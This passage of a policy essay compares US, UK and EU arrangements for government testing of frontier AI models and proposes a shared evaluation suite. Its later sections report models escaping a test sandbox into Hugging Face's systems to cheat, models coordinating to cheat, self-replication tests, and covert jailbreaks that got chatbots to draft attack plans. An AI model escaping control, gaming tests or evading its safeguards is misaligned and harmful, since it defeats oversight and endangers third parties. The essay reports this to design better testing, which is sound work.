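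The three lead officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can grant access for up to 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The government must protect the developer's secrets and guard against leaks by its own staff. Developers and officials then choose the trusted partners together.

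The last part of section 3 bars reading the section as authority for a mandatory licence, permit or advance clearance for new models, but this limit applies only to that section, and the government has other powers. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that in the two months after the order, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. She suspects that developers cooperated because resisting would have been worse for them. A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary scheme has to consider those other powers.

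The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and does not specify which organisations should do technical work, such as building the benchmark, or what resources they should have.

### CAISI or the NSA

The order followed a struggle over who should lead. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, citing people familiar with the discussions, describes the order as a win for National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in model testing. Other officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI and other companies argued for preserving CAISI's role. David Sacks, then advising the White House, worried that an overzealous process could slow the release of new models whichever agency ran it.

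The best argument for the NSA leading cyber testing is that a test can only be as realistic as its author's knowledge of real attacks. The agency spies on foreign networks and defends American ones, so it knows which weaknesses hostile states exploit and which defences stop them. A public benchmark that used this knowledge would reveal it. Hickok, who opposes the NSA's lead, accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. The NSA can also warn the operators of military networks directly when a test reveals a new kind of attack. The agency wants the job too. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that it was taking a key role in the voluntary programme.

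CAISI's supporters can reply that knowing about attacks is different from knowing how to measure a model. Excellent hackers can still underrate a model if they elicit its capabilities poorly. CAISI has done dozens of evaluations. Transformer reports that many people consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington, and names Paul Christiano, who formerly led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. CAISI's remit also includes chemistry and biology, where expertise in breaking into networks helps little.

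Trust matters too, because developers hand over unreleased models voluntarily. In Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, calls CAISI "the right institutional home" for this work. Trust is a particular problem for the NSA because it belongs to the Defense Department. Tom's Hardware reported in June that the department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and that Anthropic was suing to overturn the label. A company in that position might well hesitate to give the same department its most capable model.

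I would not put too much weight on industry's preference, however.

Companies may like CAISI partly because it cannot stop a release. The quarrel with Anthropic has also affected CAISI. The White House removed one of CAISI's directors, apparently in part because he had worked at Anthropic. The NSA, as an intelligence agency, benefits from software flaws that nobody else has found, so it could have reasons to keep quiet about a model that is good at finding them.

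The two agencies' strengths suit different jobs, so they could divide the work. The NSA could write and keep the classified test items. CAISI could set the rules for prompts, tools, repeat runs and scoring, and run an unclassified set of cyber tests under the same rules. CAISI's May agreements already provide for testing in classified settings, according to Nextgov/FCW, so its staff could help run the NSA's items if they had the clearances.

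Comparing the two sets would also expose mistakes. Suppose a model solves 70 per cent of CAISI's tasks but only 20 per cent of the NSA's, though earlier models scored about the same on both. The public tasks may have leaked into its training data, or the NSA's team may have given it the wrong tools. People with access to both sets of transcripts could find out which had happened. If the NSA ran its tests alone, it would see only the 20 per cent score and might conclude that the model was safe.

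### CAISI's resources and independence

Any plan that gives CAISI more work has to account for its size. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI gets $10 million a year. That would support about 54 people at the Software Engineering Institute's average cost of about $186,000 per employee. Computing also takes part of the budget, and FAS expects a laboratory that evaluates models to need millions of dollars' worth a year.

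CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Its first, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 after about a year, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, held the job for four days in April 2026. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and that the administration gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who heads NIST, took over as acting director and still held both jobs in November.

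Two former officials, who asked not to be named, also told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been instructed to report informally to a White House office. The story does not identify the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. Some critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money.

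Agencies that share CAISI's tests need to know whether anyone outside CAISI can change a result before they see it. To guard against this, CAISI's technical staff could sign each result and send it to every participating agency and the White House at the same time. Officials could then add their own interpretation, but they could not quietly change the score. On the administration's instructions, CAISI has already stopped publishing its reports, so other agencies cannot check the results they receive against a public version.

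### Britain and the European Union

UK AISI is closer to a central laboratory, testing models with its own staff. It has no regulatory powers, but Transformer reports that its findings feed into regulation and that it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. Britain has thus given a civilian body the lead in testing and brought security expertise to it, while the American order gives security agencies the lead and the civilian body a consultative role.

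Press estimates of UK AISI's resources differ. The Associated Press puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million a year. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. If Transformer also started from $10 million, its estimate is a little under $60 million. The budget year or the exchange rate may explain the gap. On either estimate, UK AISI has far more money per employee, which matters because computing and specialist contractors are expensive.

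Transformer offers some evidence that the funding produces results. OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This is a rough measure, because a company might leave out anything that CAISI found in classified tests. Developers have to repair these vulnerabilities whoever finds them, and UK AISI found them without any power to compel access.

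The European Union relies more on legal powers. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate the models themselves. The European Commission's AI Office can run its own evaluation to check compliance when the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate a serious risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and demand access to the model. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

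The Commission interprets the rules, tests models against them and imposes penalties, so it has much of the combined authority that critics object to in the NSA. But a developer can challenge a Commission fine in the EU's Court of Justice, while Executive Order 14409 expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the US government in court. A government that wants one agency to set and apply a standard should at least provide a way to appeal.

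### Outside assessors

FAS proposes a different kind of check. It objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right technical skills outside the process can catch a mistake. For example, if the benchmark contained faulty tasks, the NSA would have to notice its own error.

Under the proposal, the Defense Department would designate existing federally funded research centres as third-party assessors. FAS names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute. All four have secure buildings, technical staff and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose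 models they would assess. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's programme for authorising cloud services. FAS also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA.

The centres would be independent of developers but less independent of the NSA, because they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor may be slow to criticise an agency whose department renews its contract. The government could reduce this problem by having another department pay for the assessment. NIST, for instance, already sponsors the National Cybersecurity centre that MITRE runs, although that centre concentrates on security, not on testing AI models in general.

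FAS concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money but considers this manageable because the centres already exist. The extra time would depend on what the centres assess. Suppose the NSA needs 20 of the 30 days to test a model and an assessor needs 12 to repeat the important parts. If the assessor started after the NSA finished, testing would take 32 days and miss the deadline. If they worked at the same time, they could finish in 20 days, but the developer would have to give two teams access to an unreleased model.

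The assessor could do much of its work before any model arrives by looking for faulty tasks, checking the scoring and running the whole benchmark on older models whose abilities are well known. During the 30 days, it would need to repeat only a small sample of the NSA's runs, perhaps with the NSA's own copy of the model. This would catch most mistakes in the standard and some in its application, but would take a few days.

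Developers are also hiring their own assessors. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted independent evaluation firms, but the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit those firms' access and go without their evaluations. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights group, asked the news agency what role that leaves for government testing. One answer is that a government can test competing models in the same way and use classified knowledge. An auditor hired by one developer can do neither, though it may spend far longer inside the company and see much more of how its models behave.

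### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force is now the body best placed to change these arrangements. President Trump created it on 4 October 2026 to coordinate the administration's AI strategy and recommend how to oversee the technology. According to MeriTalk (2026), it has 120 days to send him its recommendations. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary.

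The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started the 120-day deadline for its recommendations and would make them due around 12 February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At the meeting, the leaders agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Michael is to build a system for developers to report incidents, and Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the White House accord, the voluntary safety pledge that AI companies signed in September. According to the White House, participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

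The force looks more likely to extend the security agencies' lead than to reverse it, since an intelligence chief chairs it and a defence official is a vice chair. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the two appointments frame model safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Sector regulators handle those subjects, so they have the most to lose if the force's recommendations cover only national security. The science advisers' report could still widen the agenda, because biosecurity and accountability need expertise that the NSA lacks.

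On 3 December, members of the force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House's list. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for checking that its models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for these controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. If everyone keeps to the timetable, the companies' auditors will be in place about six weeks before the force has to recommend how the government should oversee them.

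## Choosing the measures every agency needs

A measure belongs in the common core if several agencies would act on the result and one set of runs can serve them all. The core should therefore measure the model itself, before anyone builds a product around it, and leave out whatever depends on a particular hospital or bank. Sharing also matters more for expensive tests. An agency can easily repeat a test alone if it costs a few hundred dollars, but two agencies shouldn't each have to recruit 150 volunteers for the same laboratory trial.

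Seven measures qualify, some more clearly than others:

| Measure | Who would act on it | Test to run on every model | Closer test | What even the closer test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | Buyers, economic ministries, and testers who need a baseline | Question sets and coding tasks that software can score | New, unpublished tasks | Whether an agency's staff work better with the model |
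| Cyber operations | Security and cyber-defence agencies, regulators of banks and utilities | Short hacking exercises | Attacks on simulated networks | Defenders who fight back |
| Chemical and biological assistance | Health, defence and homeland-security departments | Sequestered question sets, one for each science | Written plans marked by specialists; laboratory trials with novices | Getting hold of materials and a laboratory |
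| Ability to act alone over long tasks | Security agencies, buyers of agents | Tasks timed against human experts | Simulated projects lasting days | Vague goals and changing instructions |
| Unrequested harmful behaviour | Any agency that would let an agent use its systems | A search of the transcripts from the other tests | Tasks with no legitimate solution | Behaviour that changes when a model detects a test |
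| Persuasion | Election, health and consumer-protection bodies | Scripted conversations | Randomised trials with members of the public | Reaching an audience in the first place |
| Strength of safeguards | Every agency, for different reasons | A fixed set of harmful requests | Timed attacks by experts; covert tests of the product on sale | Attackers with more time or skill |

UK AISI already covers most of the measures every agency needs. Its researchers have tested more than 30 systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using methods that range from automatically marked questions to experiments with people. Automatically marked questions measure what a model knows or can do by itself. Agencies usually also want to know how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, which the think tank CSIS recommends measuring in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation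 for Beginners* (2026). A state laboratory already has money, staff and equipment, so it may need only one piece of advice from a model, whereas a novice with the same advice would still lack those resources.

### General capability

In April 2026 CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, with three American models. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of them were not public: a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, and PortBench, which CAISI built to test whether a model can rewrite a software tool in another programming language. These are some of the results, in per cent except for the last row:

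| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimated from a subset) | 32 |
| PortBench | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| Public software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79 | 63 | 46 | no result |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
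| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99 | 94 | 96 | 92 |
| Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

DeepSeek reported that V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public software benchmark but by 16 on PortBench, which is private. The wider gap on PortBench could mean that V4 had already seen the public tasks, or only that the private test is harder. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, so it couldn't have picked the ones that made the Chinese model look bad.

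CAISI calculates the combined score with a method borrowed from school examinations. The method gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the gap between the two determines the model's chance of solving the task. A lead of 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 by 460 points, so its odds are about 12.5 times as high, and it would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time. Because each model gets only one ability score, the result can hide strengths in particular subjects. DeepSeek V4 finished 199 points behind Opus 4.6 despite beating it on all three mathematics benchmarks.

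Tests like these cost little to run once they are written. CAISI allowed each model up to a million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) for each of the 285 hacking exercises, counting some tokens more heavily than others. At DeepSeek's price of $3.48 per million output tokens, running the whole set once would cost around $1,000. CAISI also compared the cost of doing the same work with different models, which buyers can use directly. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

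Security agencies need the general score because it helps them spot bad tests. If a model does very well in science overall but poorly on dangerous chemistry, testers should suspect refusals or weak elicitation before concluding that it is safe.

### Cyber operations

Most cyber testing starts with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73 per cent success rate for Anthropic's model on expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

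A real attack requires dozens of such steps in a row, so UK AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview captured the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished but averaged 16 steps. A tester who recorded only passes and failures would have scored Opus 4.6 the same as a model that could not get past the first machine.

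UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The later version also completed a second network, which the earlier version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. When a task has many steps, a small improvement on each step can greatly increase the chance of finishing. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the model had one try at each, raising the success rate per step from 96.3 to 98.4 per cent would raise the rate of full captures from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10. Real agents can go back and try again, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest why an agency should retest a model even after an update that its developer considers minor.

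UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt. That costs about $350 at DeepSeek's output price, and many American models cost more. The models were still making progress when they reached the limit, so these scores may understate what an attacker with a larger budget could do.

The simulated networks are also easier to attack than many real ones. The model starts with network access, no defenders respond, and it is not penalised for setting off an alarm. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems once it had network access. It plans to add active defences to later tests.

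Results on well-defended targets are harder to interpret. OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra at its highest cyber level, but *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the outside security laboratory Irregular, reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, against 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest. But Astra produced a working attack on a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours in OpenAI's own assessment, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The two teams used different targets and may have meant different things by "hardened", so a shared suite should list the defences on each target.

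Even a realistic test can't predict how much damage a model will cause. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports one argument from sceptics, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its release caused no catastrophe. The number of attacks also depends on who has access, what they want and how quickly defenders repair their systems. Defenders can begin some of those repairs with the same models. UK AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used several models to look for mistakes in the settings of its own cloud platform. CISA could ask for a similar test on the systems that hospitals and water companies run.

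### Chemistry and biology

UK AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. By 2025 the best models were beating those scores by up to 60 per cent.

UK AISI also asked people without scientific training to write laboratory protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that ratio would mean 54 per cent of the model group had too. Marking a protocol takes more judgement than marking the answer to a question, so UK AISI had AI models score each protocol out of ten, then tested some of the protocols in a laboratory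 to check the scores.

DualChem, the 600-question benchmark on which models averaged about 50 per cent, covers molecular design, synthesis and the handling of information. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse high-risk, low-benefit questions more often, but they told FedScoop that they found no such relationship. The models' ratings of each question's danger also differed considerably from experts' ratings. A health or security agency can use these results to ask developers for better refusals, regardless of how accurate the models are.

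Scale's research lead also described DualChem as a study of how much a novice gains from a model, but the published account doesn't mention any novice participants. A set of questions can measure how much help a model offers, but finding out how much of that help a novice can use requires a further test.

The suite should report chemistry and biology separately. A pathogen can spread from person to person, while the harm from a chemical is usually limited by the amount someone makes and releases. This difference comes up in the discussion of *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A merged score would also hide which specialists need to look at the model next.

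The best evidence on what novices can do in a laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who marked the results did not know which group each sample came from.

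Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three of the five tasks, against 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, although chance could explain a gap of that size. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with models than without. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all the results and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the data were consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a 2.6-fold gain.

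The trial didn't show that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core sequence. It also supplied a working laboratory and the materials, so it can't be used to estimate what an amateur could do at home. One of its two funders, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, was consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

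Such trials are expensive. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, for a total of about 22,600 hours. At a hypothetical $20 an hour, their pay would come to about $450,000, before the cost of staff, equipment and a secure laboratory.

### Why question scores and trials with people disagree

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a large effect. Novices solved biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. They also beat experts who had no models on three of the four benchmarks where a comparison was possible. The sample was small, with 10 people doing the written and multiple-choice problems and 47 others doing the coding ones. Still, the models don't explain the large difference from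 the laboratory trial's result, since novices in both studies had OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

Part of the explanation is that people don't get everything they could from a model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models often scored higher on their own than novices did when using them. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, and people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Benchmark questions are usually written by experts and already contain the right details and terms, whereas a beginner has to work out what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong. This happened in one of the laboratory tasks, where the models often recommended the wrong materials.

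Manual skill is another part. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video can show how to hold a pipette.

A model may also give most of its help to people who will fail later anyway. Imagine 100 novices, of whom only 10 have the patience and dexterity for bench work. With the internet alone, 20 of the 100 find a workable plan, including 9 of the 10 capable ones. With a model, 80 find a workable plan, including all 10. The number of workable plans quadruples, but the number of finished experiments rises only from 9 to 10.

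A security agency with 30 days to judge a new model has to rely mostly on question sets and simulated tasks. Low scores on these are more conclusive than high ones. If a model with no safeguards and good tools can't answer the questions a novice would need to ask, the novice can't get the answers from it. A high score proves only that the model can give this help, which is a good reason for temporary precautions and a closer look by specialists.

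An agency should give trials more weight when deciding whether to keep those precautions for years, or how to divide a budget between controls on models and controls on laboratory supplies. Even then, an inconclusive trial is a poor reason to remove a safeguard. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, because novices will get better at using models and the models have improved.

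Cyber is different because an AI agent can carry out the attack itself. A test in which an agent attacks a simulated network without a human operator comes close to the event that worries CISA, so its results should outweigh those of a trial with volunteers. An economic ministry has little use for volunteer trials in any field because it needs scores on the same measures for 30 or more models, and only automated tests can supply them.

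### Long tasks and unrequested behaviour

Testers usually measure how long a model can work alone by its time horizon. They record or estimate how long human experts need for each task, then work out the task length at which the model still succeeds in, say, 80 per cent of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes on UK AISI's short cyber exercises. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two later models exceeded that trend.

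A time horizon is expressed in minutes or hours of human work, so officials in any agency can understand it without knowing the tasks. It is less exact than it looks. UK AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or longer, and the newest models complete nearly all of them. The institute also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over the years, but this understates what they could do with more. A core measure should therefore include tasks from several fields, such as software and office work, and report the token limit alongside the horizon.

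UK AISI also tests some abilities that an agent would need to escape human control. Models' success rate on its simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. However, the institute had no evidence at that point of models attempting this spontaneously.

Models have since broken other rules without being asked. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its cyber tests had escaped their isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training had coordinated to cheat some weeks earlier, after OpenAI accidentally gave them impossible tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes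 rule-breaking in UK AISI's cyber tests too, including an attempt to get into the institute's test infrastructure.

An agency can look for this behaviour most easily by searching the transcripts of tests it has already run. The searchers need a written list of what counts, such as using a password that nobody supplied or deleting a log. A more direct test would include some tasks that are impossible within the rules and record whether the model reports the problem or breaks a rule to get round it. After the Hugging Face incident, nobody should run such tasks on a computer with a route to the internet.

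The report should give the number of violations, how serious they were and how many runs the testers examined. Even at two violations per 1,000 runs, a benefits agency whose agent processes 50,000 claims a month would expect about 100 violations a month, and would want to know whether they were misplaced files or altered payments.

### Persuasion

The case for including persuasion in the core is weaker. Election officials, health departments and consumer-protection agencies might act on the results, but a power-grid operator would not. The danger also depends heavily on factors outside the model. CSIS points out that a model can produce propaganda in bulk without reaching an audience. UK AISI does track persuasion, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a rise in models' persuasive abilities.

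A scripted test can cover some related behaviour for very little money. In June 2026 UK AISI published RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems admit to being AI when a user asks, in text and speech and in five languages. The test would interest an agency concerned with fraud, but it doesn't measure whether a system changes anyone's mind.

To measure how persuasive a model is, testers need human volunteers. They might ask 3,000 people for their views on a minor policy, then randomly assign them to discuss it with a model that argues for it, read a leaflet making the same case, or chat with the model about something else. They would ask again straight afterwards and a month later. If support rose by 6 points in the first group, 4 in the leaflet group and not at all in the third, the model's advantage over the leaflet would be 2 points. That is a small effect for one conversation, but a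 company or foreign government could use a model to hold millions of them.

An online trial costs far less than a laboratory one, but a government that experiments with changing its citizens' opinions invites suspicion. The testers should choose dull topics, get informed consent and tell the participants afterwards what the model was trying to do. One trial a year, with the most capable models on sale at the time, would probably be enough.

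### The strength of safeguards

The most informative measure of the safeguards on the version that users get is how long an expert takes to defeat them. UK AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, but the effort required to defeat the safeguards has varied widely. For some kinds of request, it rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart, which is the difference between 15 minutes and 10 hours.

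UK AISI took six hours to develop a single method that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. A safeguard result applies only to the version the testers attacked, so the suite must leave time to test again after a developer updates its safeguards.

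UK AISI does this work with the developers' help. CyberScoop reported that, for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of the safeguards, models without any protections and access to internal monitoring systems. With this help, testers can find more flaws, and developers can repair them before release. But the testers learn less about what happens when an ordinary customer starts asking for dangerous things.

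The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, took the opposite approach in spring 2026, testing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. Its investigators randomly assigned two of the products to a scenario about mass casualties and the other two to a scenario about the electricity grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that all four refused some requests, removed information or suspended an account, but that the investigators got past each product's protections in under 12 hours. After consulting experts, GAO judged the resulting attack plans "largely viable", according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO withheld its methods and did not say which product gave which answers.

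Because the testing was covert, GAO could test the companies' monitoring as well as the models. One company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors couldn't tell whether that was a safety measure or an error, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

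GAO has good evidence that a determined person could get past these safeguards within a day or two. The evidence can't be used to rank the four products, because each had one trial and they didn't all face the same scenario. GAO also didn't measure uplift. Anthropic questioned whether the models had offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search, and GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful. OpenAI objected that the report didn't always separate what ChatGPT supplied from what the investigators added. This is a fair complaint, because the investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience.

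The companies also said that their safeguards had improved since the spring. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer answers, though nobody outside the company has verified this. A shared suite could check such claims by repeating the covert test twice a year with the same scenarios for every product, several investigators on each, and a comparison group that uses only a search engine.

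### Cyber only, or a broad core

Executive Order 14409 limits its benchmark to cyber capability, and there are defensible reasons for that. Attackers can do all their work on a computer, while someone who wants to make a pathogen or a nuclear weapon still needs materials and equipment that no model can supply. CSIS thinks cyber threats are arriving faster than others, both for this reason and because developers train models so heavily on code. Cyber tests are also better, since a simulated break-in either succeeds or fails. And a government with 30 days and a small staff may be able to test one capability well but not seven. Extra measures would also strengthen an objection that the newsletter article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* makes to government testing in general, that checks before release would slow American developers while their foreign rivals carried on.

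Cyber scores are a poor guide to a model's other capabilities. CAISI's comparison found DeepSeek V4 slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 in mathematics, about level in science and well behind in hacking. A future model could have the same profile at a higher level, with dangerous biology skills and middling cyber skills. It would not count as a covered frontier model under the order, so the order's scheme would not give the government early access to it. Cyber scores also don't show how a model will use its skills. In the Hugging Face break-in, the test was meant to measure the models' skill at hacking, and a benchmark of cyber capability would have missed their willingness to use it on somebody else's systems.

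AI is also quickly changing what people can do in biology, at least if they are experts. CSIS describes work from August 2026 in which researchers used specialised models to design viruses that infect bacteria, tested nearly 300 of the designs and obtained 16 that worked. The team needed trained scientists, a well-equipped laboratory and extensive screening, so the work is weak evidence about what novices could do. But a government should want to know when general-purpose models start to give similar help to a hostile laboratory.

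American practice already covers more risks than the order does. CAISI's agreements with developers cover biological and chemical risks as well as cyber risks. Most civilian agencies would have no use for a core set of measures that covered only cyber risks.

A broad core need not cost much more than a narrow one, as long as the agencies accept different depths of testing. Suppose they run two sets of 280 questions, one in chemistry and one in biology, ten times each. At 20,000 tokens per answer, the 5,600 answers would use 112 million tokens, only a little more than UK AISI allows for a single attempt at its simulated network. Writing the questions is the expensive part, but the agencies pay for it once and can use the same questions to test many models.

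Every new model could therefore go through the quick tests for general capability, cyber, chemistry, biology, long tasks and safeguards, and the testers could search all the transcripts for unrequested behaviour. Every model would also be tested on the simulated networks, because cyber is the most immediate danger. Specialists in biology or chemistry would examine a model closely only when its scores were high or had jumped since the last version. The laboratory trial and the persuasion trial would run once a year, outside the 30 days, using the best models at the time.

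## Building tests for particular sectors

The common core tests the model itself, while a sector module starts from a job that people in the sector already do and helps a buyer or regulator decide whether a model can take over part of it. According to Smith, NIST's draft guide to benchmark testing recommends that testers begin by writing down what they want to measure and how the results will be used. For a sector module, nurses, loan officers or control-room engineers can best answer both questions, but few of them have ever written a test item.

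The steps below follow a hypothetical module for a group of public hospitals. The hospitals want a model to draft the list of medicines in a discharge letter, which tells a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what the patient should now take.

### Choosing tasks with the people who do them

The testers spend two weeks on the wards with pharmacists and junior doctors, and log what each person does, how long it takes and what goes wrong. They watch the work because people asked to list their tasks in a meeting, though that would be quicker, leave out what they do without thinking. In the log, compiling a medicines list takes about 20 minutes. Staff spend most of that time resolving conflicts between the family doctor's records, the ward chart and what the patient says, so a test that gave the model one clean list would omit the hard part of the job.

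The testers then choose tasks by how often they come up and how much damage a mistake would do. Choosing by frequency alone can miss rare but dangerous cases. If one patient in 500 takes a particularly dangerous medicine, a random sample of 200 cases will contain 0.4 such patients on average, and often none. The testers therefore deliberately include 20 of these cases alongside 180 ordinary ones.

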